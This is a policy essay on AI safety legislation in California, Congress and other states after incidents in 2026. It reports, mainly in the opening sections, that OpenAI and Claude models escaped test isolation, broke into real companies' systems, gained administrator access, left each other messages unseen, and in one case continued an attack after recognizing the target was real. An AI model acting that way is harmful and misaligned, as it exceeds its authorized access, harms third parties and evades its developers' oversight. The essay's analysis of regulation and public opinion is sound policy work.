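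### The July incidents

AI companies test whether their models can hack by giving them tasks inside isolated computer systems. In July, several OpenAI models got around that isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to test questions they could not solve. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. No human had directed the attack, and it did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

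OpenAI was slow to understand what its models were doing. One of its teams noticed in late May that models were leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs. It later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

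The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, found that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

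Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to one of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The mistaken instructions support that view. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and the oldest of its models involved continued its attack after recognizing that the target was a real company. The Next Web reported that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time.

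These incidents mattered because the models attacked real targets that no person had chosen, and because several leading companies had failed to contain their own tests. No injuries are known, and the reported losses were small.

### What the law missed

California didn't require OpenAI to report the hack, because nobody was hurt and the company hadn't released the research model. The summaries of internal risk that large developers send the state wouldn't have covered it either, because they describe risk assessments rather than particular break-ins.

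The European Union had a similar gap. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay that relays reporting by the New York Times. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to covering the research model because its duties began before training. It isn't clear that the bill would have prevented the hack, though. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, and OpenAI could do that but didn't know in time that it needed to.

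Without a reporting rule, the public and even the victims depended on the companies to look for incidents and disclose them voluntarily. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and it found them only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

By July 23, the incident had already "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology," according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued for doing safety work in the open. On August 3 he called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI itself asked for a stricter SB 53 eighteen days later.

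More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). They were warning about the future, but unlike the signers of the 2023 letters, they were writing after something had gone wrong.

### The September warnings and the first signatures

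On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

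Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate or reveal much about the motives of colleagues who kept their shares. Fortune counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, and reported that it stood out partly because of the public backing from a senior colleague.

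The September warnings were about a different danger from the July incidents. Hubinger said he thought "the risk from present models is low", according to NDTV. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. A legislator who wanted to prevent another Hugging Face hack would write rules about containment and reporting, while one who shared Hubinger's fear would want some way to slow or stop the development of new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month for pacing frontier AI development. Parekh writes that President Trump called the idea a hoax in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference.

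Newsom signed two AI safety bills the day after Coxon resigned. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, seemed to connect his bill to the news. "Just this week we learned" that the most powerful AI systems pose "real threats to humanity", he said in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney didn't name his source, but he probably meant the Anthropic researchers, in which case he was describing their forecast as an established fact.

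The bill's history suggests that the warnings played a much smaller role. McNerney introduced it on February 21, 2025, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7 on January 27, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. Both dates fall well before the Hugging Face hack. McNerney also said that the law carried out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) shows that the panel did recommend independent evaluation of models, but in March 2025, about a month after he introduced the bill. The panel may have helped the bill advance, but it can't have inspired the original version unless McNerney knew about the recommendation in advance.

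SB 813 is also mild, since the framework it creates is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, according to MLex (2026). In his signing statement, Newsom cited the "scale and potential consequences of this technology", as quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). That phrase is broad enough to cover anything from a hack to human extinction. Illinois's SB 315, which makes audits compulsory, became law on July 6, two weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its models had done.

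The first official measure that clearly responded to the summer's events was an executive order Newsom announced on September 18. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom was "facing alarm over rogue AI incidents" and had revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff mechanism for frontier models but didn't require one, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026). The order also told state agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

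The timing suggests that the warnings mattered too. Newsom issued the order more than eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only ten days after Coxon's post. Timing alone can't show whether warnings or incidents moved him, however, because new ones of both kinds arrived in the same weeks. His experts began work after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which republished a CalMatters story. By late September, Parekh writes, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for.

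Newsom may have been changing his mind even earlier. In his 2024 veto message, he asked for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused him of abandoning that standard in another executive order about 18 months later, which would have been in the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face hack. By September, he had much better evidence to cite than in 2024 or the spring.

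### Newsom's November proposals

Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18. The four experts who advised on them were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Different experts had led his 2025 working group.

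The California governor's office gave both incidents and warnings as reasons. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It also cites "escalating concerns" about companies' efforts to have AI create new AI models, and warns that humans could lose control over the technology's development. SB 53's findings had named loss of control as a risk in 2025, when there was no case like July's to cite.

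The individual proposals divide more clearly. These are the ones that respond most directly to what went wrong in July, as described by Lost Coast Outpost and in the governor's announcement:

- independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, so that a model doesn't escape scrutiny because its developer hasn't released it;
- reports of more kinds of safety incident, with a deadline of 48 hours for critical ones instead of 15 days;
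- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees;
- state licensing of auditors, and possibly state officials who assign auditors to companies.

The last of these would address a problem that Rif Saurous, an auditor at the nonprofit evaluator METR, described to California senators in October. Saurous said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

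The proposal that attracted the most attention, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, has a weaker connection to the July incident. Officials would use that power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, but OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its security alert went off. The damage came from the weeks when it hadn't understood the problem. A shutdown power would help if a company knew about the danger but kept the model running because stopping would cost too much.

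The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement is based on a forecast. The governor's office describes the danger, a model that designs its successor without human input, as a "scenario", though companies already use AI to help develop AI. The experts would make them disclose how much computing power they spend on automating that work. Supporters differ on how far the proposal goes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the recommendations for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but the governor's office wrote only of a "power to cap" it.

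None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. The timing may also have a political explanation that has little to do with AI. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he promoted the plan in Washington and attacked Trump for leaving companies to regulate themselves.

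### Congress and the same events

Members of Congress heard about the same hack and the same warnings but passed nothing. Parekh writes that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had a draft bill to require safety testing on the day in April that Anthropic declared its Mythos model too dangerous to release. Such a bill takes more than a day to write, so the announcement probably didn't cause it. Five months later the bill was on hold, along with dozens of others. Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill for a kill switch after the Hugging Face hack, but couldn't interest enough of his colleagues. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said that a vote on AI legislation probably wouldn't come until 2027.

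President Trump opposed new regulation, which he has said would hurt innovation and help China. In a June executive order, his administration promised a voluntary scheme for assessing models, but has been criticized for keeping the details private, according to MLex. So a serious incident was not enough to produce a law where the people in power didn't want one.

By December 4, members of Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

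- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

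In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress.

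| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Incident, forecast or both |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6 | Forecast: its sponsor wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed September 9 | Forecast, along with expert advice, in its author's statement |
| Newsom's executive order | Announced September 18 | Mainly incidents |
| Newsom's November proposals | Not yet a bill | Both, explicitly |
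| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Provisions fit both: evaluations and power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Mainly forecast: approval before release, a stage the July research model never reached |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Provisions fit both: liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Forecast: the ban covers systems that do not yet exist, and possible precursors |

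For the federal bills, the last column is inferred from what each bill would do. This is weaker evidence than a sponsor's own explanation, because a member of Congress could support the power to block a model out of fear of either hackers or extinction.

### Was the autumn a panic?

Several writers thought the fear went beyond the evidence. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argued that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle AI's dangers. He believes lawmakers should regulate AI's particular uses, such as in medicine or national security, rather than AI as a single technology. He noted that Trump and Lina Khan, Biden's combative antitrust regulator, both favored using existing law.

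Khan's position supports Lind less than he suggests. In the post he quotes, she also wrote that the government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Regulation by use would also have been hard to apply to the July hack, because OpenAI was still testing the research model and hadn't put it to any use. California's legislation was hardly rushed, since McNerney introduced SB 813 more than 18 months before Newsom signed it. Lind's complaint better fits the proposed federal ban on superintelligence, which would pause development and define precursors broadly.

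A court may soon test Lind's main claim. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), he alleges that the company was negligent in securing its tests, misled consumers about safety and withheld information from regulators. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that courts have more often applied to harms from products such as guns and opioids. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology called these "novel, untested legal arguments". If Bonta wins, existing law will prove stronger than many supporters of new rules assume, but Vartanian's other objection, that a lawsuit comes after the damage,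 would still stand.

Bode (2026) was harsher in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. He called the extinction claims "completely unsubstantiated" and dismissed the people making them as young technicians without the experience or credentials to judge. He thought the real scandal was that American regulators no longer function. He is right that nobody has shown that AI is about to kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, with no established method for checking it.

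But Bode was partly arguing against a claim the researchers hadn't made. He wrote that Coxon expected software to gain "full human-level awareness", but in the statements quoted above, Coxon and Hubinger talk about what AI might do and don't mention awareness. OpenAI's models didn't need awareness to break into Hugging Face. Bode's point about credentials is also weak, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the extinction statement in 2023. He accepted that automated hacking had "turned a frightening new corner" and that fear about this narrow aspect was authentic. He and the people he was mocking therefore largely agree about the danger that most of Newsom's proposals address.

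Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate in September, as they had seemed to do about once a year since the 2023 pause letter. He blamed misleading metaphors such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", which he argued make software sound like a creature with a will of its own and lead lawmakers to the wrong rules. Anthropic's review gives him some support. It found that the models were trying to complete the task they had been given, though in the wrong place, and it found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own.

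Even in plainer language, the Hugging Face hack was a security failure that no law required anyone to report. Automated programs used stolen credentials to enter the company's servers. Sinha also names the hack as one of two triggers for the September debate. In 2023, by contrast, ChatGPT's success had alarmed people, but no frontier model had done anything comparable.

### Earlier warnings and what had happened by December 2026

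Some of the earlier warnings were specific enough to check, and the least accurate was about recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport doesn't name the engineer, and his account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what most researchers expected. But the forecast was wrong by years. In 2026 Hubinger said that the process was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, while Newsom's office still treated an AI that designs its successor without human help as something to prevent.

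Senator Scott Wiener's forecast in early 2024 that much larger models might have hazardous capabilities was much more accurate, and for hacking it came true within three years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published the latest evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. As of April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

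The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The July incidents partly address these limitations, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defenses. Neither the test nor the incidents show that a model can cause damage on the scale Wiener's bill was meant to prevent, which was $500 million for cyberattacks. The published accounts of the July incidents describe stolen credentials and limited amounts of data, which is far less damage than that.

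The 2024 letter from current and former AI company employees warned of a loss of control that could end in human extinction. A limited loss of control has since happened. For days, OpenAI's models did things that the company hadn't authorized and didn't know about. Staff regained control after they noticed, started shutting the tests down and quarantined the main model, whereas the letter's signers most feared a loss of control that people couldn't reverse.

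Other predicted harms have not occurred. No one is known to have used a frontier model to carry out a biological, chemical or nuclear attack with mass casualties, which was the first danger that SB 1047's supporters named. No frontier model is known to have caused mass deaths through its own actions, and no developer has permanently lost control of one. These facts don't refute the warnings, because most gave no date and a rare disaster may not happen for years even when the risk is real. Coxon did give a date, so his warning can be checked at the end of 2029.

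## Did frontier bills crowd out laws on present-day harms?

Frontier bills don't seem to have kept many other AI bills from passing. Frontier laws made up less than 2% of the AI laws that US states enacted in 2025, and California passed laws on companion chatbots in the same legislative sessions as its laws on AI safety. Broad bills against discrimination by automated systems failed across the country, including in states that never passed a frontier law. Opposition from businesses, governors and the Trump administration explains those failures better than competition from frontier bills does. Laws on present-day harms face a larger threat from Congress, which could override them as part of a deal on frontier models but has not yet done so.

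### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature and an essay by the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged people to stop dwelling on AI doomsday and focus on the harm AI was already doing. Their argument depends on people having a limited amount of concern, so that fear of extinction leaves less for biased software or deepfakes.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI's existential risks, one only about its immediate risks, and one only about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so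 that the writing style would be the same for every group.

In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various harms. In May, they asked 3,000 people in the United States and Britain two separate questions, how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter, because they suspected that the first question had mixed these up. In June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

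The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
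|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and is the one result that supports the distraction argument. It did not reappear a month later, when more people answered the same question. Participants in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

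The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming news. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could give every harm a high score. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a paid-study website, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. The experiments also took place two years before AI models broke into real companies' systems, when fewer events backed up the existential headlines.

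News could also distract people in a way this design doesn't test. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about hiring software, which readers then never see. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines they showed people, so they couldn't observe editors' choices. They cite a study of British news headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, but the tone of that coverage doesn't show whether it displaced other stories. Measuring displacement would require counting stories on both subjects over several years and checking whether those about present-day harms became rarer as those about extinction became more common.

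Even a perfect study of public opinion couldn't settle what legislatures do. A legislator can worry about discrimination as much as ever and still have her staff spend the summer on a different bill. Small organized groups can also matter more than the public, as the sponsors of SB 1047 did. In 2025 Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which sponsored a California bill on automated decisions, said that "poll after poll" showed Americans wanted strong AI laws. The bill stalled despite this public concern.

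### How many state laws concern frontier models?

Trackers of state legislation disagree about how many AI laws exist because they define AI laws differently. The policy-tracking firm MultiState includes budget items and laws on self-driving cars. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 laws from 634 bills in 2024 and 144 laws from 1,208 bills in 2025. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director, Brennen (2026), counts another 109 in the first half of 2026.

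| Period | State AI laws | Laws on frontier models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 99 (MultiState) | None | 0% |
| 2025 | 144 (MultiState) or 159 (NYU) | 2: California and New York | 1.3–1.4% |
| January to July 1, 2026 | 109 (NYU) | 1, in part: Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers | 0.9% |

Illinois's frontier law misses the table by five days. Adding it brings the share for 2026 to just under 2%.

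Most of the other laws dealt with harms that were already happening. MultiState found that 67 of the 144 laws in 2025 restricted deepfakes, 22 regulated only the government's own use of AI, and 27 required nothing of anyone. The remaining 28 placed duties on private companies that build or use AI, so companies had the most reason to fight them. Two of those 28 were frontier laws.

A longer count had similar results. In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favors stronger protections for children, sorted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject. He counted 82 laws in 38 states on deepfakes, 24 on discrimination and other high-risk uses of automated decisions, and 10 on chatbots. Frontier laws are a few of the 19 he classified under transparency.

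These counts measure only what legislatures finished, though, and a single frontier bill can take far more work than a deepfake bill. SB 1047 went through five amended versions in less than three months. A better test is whether the states that spent time on frontier bills fell behind on other AI policy, and they didn't. MultiState also counts major actions on AI policy over several years, including regulations and executive orders. California leads with 38, followed by Texas with 16 and Illinois and New York with 15 each, so the three states with frontier laws are among the four most active. That doesn't prove that frontier bills displaced nothing, since states with large technology industries and busy legislatures would probably pass more AI laws of every kind. California might have had 40 major actions without SB 53. But if frontier bills had used up a large share of legislators' time,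 the loss should be easier to see in these totals.

Efforts to pass broad laws against algorithmic discrimination did collapse as frontier laws arrived. Colorado had passed such a law in 2024, and legislators elsewhere introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, but all of them failed (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, 2025). Virginia's bill came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). In 2026 Brennen described a "near total collapse" of these broad protections.

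The timing fits the crowding-out claim, but Virginia and nearly every other state where these bills failed have never enacted a frontier law. Brennen and colleagues attribute the change partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programs, which made discrimination a riskier subject for a bill. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a general retreat from broad frameworks toward narrower disclosure rules. SB 53 was part of the same trend, since it replaced a more demanding bill and relies mainly on disclosure.

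### Why AB 1018 stalled while SB 53 passed

The best single case for crowding out comes from California. AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required businesses and public agencies to tell people when an automated system was used in an important decision about them, such as whether they got a job, an apartment or a place at a school. It would also have let people appeal and required developers to test their systems for bias. On September 13, 2025, the state Senate gave final approval to SB 53 and moved AB 1018 to its inactive file. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* shows that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, requested the move.

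Bauer-Kahan had announced the pause herself a day earlier and, as a member of the Assembly, needed a senator to request it, so the request was not as bad as it looks. Wiener had also voted for her bill in committee in July, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

AB 1018 also got hearings. It passed five committees and the full Assembly, where the vote was 50 to 16. One of those committees was Senate Appropriations, which uses the suspense file to weigh what bills would cost the state and quietly stops many of them. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices* reports that the suspense file delayed a proposal to register AI auditors, much like the one Newsom later signed as AB 1405. AB 1018 survived the suspense file and needed only a final vote in the Senate and another in the Assembly to accept the amendments.

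CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill also had more than 70 opponents. Hospitals, the health-care company Kaiser Permanente and the medical software company Epic said it would raise costs and harm patient care. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and OpenAI, ran video advertisements against it. Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, opposed this bill too. The state courts' policymaking body estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year and warned that courts might have to give up software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Gordon said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 that week than she had ever seen trying to kill any other AI bill. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped stop the bill.

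Some of these objections were open to challenge. The $300 million estimate seemed inconsistent with the state Department of Technology's report that it had found no high-risk automated systems in any state agency. Legislators had also already made large concessions, such as exempting generative AI models and delaying audits of developers until 2030. But the objections all concern what AB 1018 would have required, and nobody in these accounts says that the Senate lacked time because of SB 53.

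AB 1018 would have regulated far more organizations than SB 53, which places most of its duties on a handful of very large AI developers. AB 1018 would have applied to employers, landlords, hospitals, banks, schools and courts across the state, and each of those groups had its own lobbyists. A bill that broad would probably have struggled even in a year with no frontier bill, and Bauer-Kahan's proposal did. CalMatters counted 2025 as the proposal's third year of failure, so the first was in 2023, before Wiener had introduced SB 1047.

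Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who audits algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters it was "disappointing" that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time". Of the people involved, she comes closest to describing crowding out, and she was in a position to notice it because she had advised officials in Sacramento. If foundations, experts and advocates had shifted their work toward catastrophic risk, AB 1018 could have lost allies while still getting all its hearings. But Raji didn't name the frontier bill as the rival priority in that interview, and she said she saw corporate influence behind the delay.

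### Did SB 53 use up the governor's goodwill?

Newsom's support was probably harder to get than time in the Senate. Gordon thought AB 1018 could have passed, but that its supporters chose to pause it and work with the governor. The *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office also mentioned "productive conversations" with the governor's office. A governor who wants to look tough on AI without alienating the industry might sign one prominent AI law and reject others. SB 53 could then have hurt AB 1018 even if no legislator had to choose between them.

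Newsom's decisions that autumn only partly fit the theory. He vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated systems, and AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots. But he signed SB 243, a less demanding chatbot bill. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine when they might reasonably think otherwise, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Technology companies had objected strongly to AB 1064. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, joined a letter opposing it and argued in its *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025) that the bill would ban any chatbot a child could possibly use.

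Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53, which placed a lighter burden on companies. He did much the same with chatbots, accepting the lighter bill and rejecting the heavier one. The burden on companies predicts his choices better than whether a bill dealt with future catastrophes or present-day harms.

The next year, Newsom signed both new safety measures and bills on present-day harms, which suggests that he did not have a limited appetite for AI laws. He signed the safety bills SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and three laws protecting children online a day later, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). On September 30 he signed SB 947, a new version of the workplace bill he had vetoed in 2025. It prohibits employers from relying only on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone, and no other state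 has such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. He also signed AB 1883, which limits surveillance at work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted both workplace laws as wins and credited labor groups with championing them in Alajaji (2026), *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*.

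AB 1018, by contrast, did not pass. The Senate took it off the inactive file on August 21, 2026, amended it twice and had it ready for a final vote by August 30. FastDemocracy lists no vote after that, and the session ended on August 31. WilmerHale reports that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills in the last hours of the session, so the Senate may have run short of time. If it did, SB 813 and AB 1405 were at most a small share of the bills it had to handle.

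### The chatbot laws

One of the three children's laws was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law adds many requirements to SB 243. Companies that offer companion chatbots must verify users' ages, give parents controls, limit targeted advertising to children and provide quick help in a crisis. They must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits, two requirements that Tobey and colleagues found in no other state's chatbot law. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf.

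Legislators did this in the same session as the safety bills, and some of the same people worked on both. Bauer-Kahan helped write Adam's Law and also carried AB 1018 and one of the two audit bills, and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 813 and the workplace law. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the talks on Adam's Law. The companies had enough lobbyists to deal with several AI bills at once, and the legislature evidently had the capacity to do so too.

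Frontier laws might even have helped legislators address present-day harms. Risk assessments and outside audits were central to the debate over frontier models, and by 2026 legislators had spent three years learning how to write such rules. Adam's Law uses similar tools to protect children. However, there is no direct evidence that these tools came from the frontier bills, and AB 1018 had also included assessments and audits.

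Other states also acted on chatbots. Brennen counted more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Eight of the laws came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that chatbots far outpaced every other category of AI legislation.

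If another subject did displace discrimination bills, children's safety is a better candidate than catastrophic risk. Chatbot bills were far more numerous, appealed to both parties, and reached the same committees while discrimination bills were dying. In 2026, a legislator who wanted to act on AI could back a chatbot bill named after a child who had died instead of a discrimination bill that the White House would call "woke". In that case, bills on one present-day harm would have crowded out bills on another. The numbers alone can't establish this, since discrimination bills may have failed because they were unpopular and left a gap for chatbot bills to fill.

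### Who delayed the rules in Colorado and Europe?

Colorado's AI Act would have required companies to take care that their automated systems did not discriminate, assess the systems' impact and disclose how they used them. In 2025 Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it reluctantly, urged legislators to change it during a special session. He argued that Colorado should not "hamper development and expansion of new technologies" and said he would prefer a federal framework, Hayden reports. The legislators couldn't agree on a new text, so they postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. Polis then proposed repealing and replacing it, according to DU CAID, which follows AI legislation in Colorado. Legislators cut it back considerably in 2026.

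Frontier rules had no visible part in this. Colorado has never enacted any, and Polis's stated reasons were about the burden on technology companies. Trump's officials added pressure by citing the act as an example of "woke" state regulation. Colorado also kept passing laws on other present-day harms. DU CAID lists three deepfake laws from 2024 and 2025, including one on AI-generated sexual images shared without consent.

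The European Union is a harder case, because its rules for the most capable models took effect while its rules on discrimination and similar harms were delayed. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, education and credit, were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone most of these high-risk duties to as late as December 2027. Negotiators reached a political agreement on it in the spring of 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

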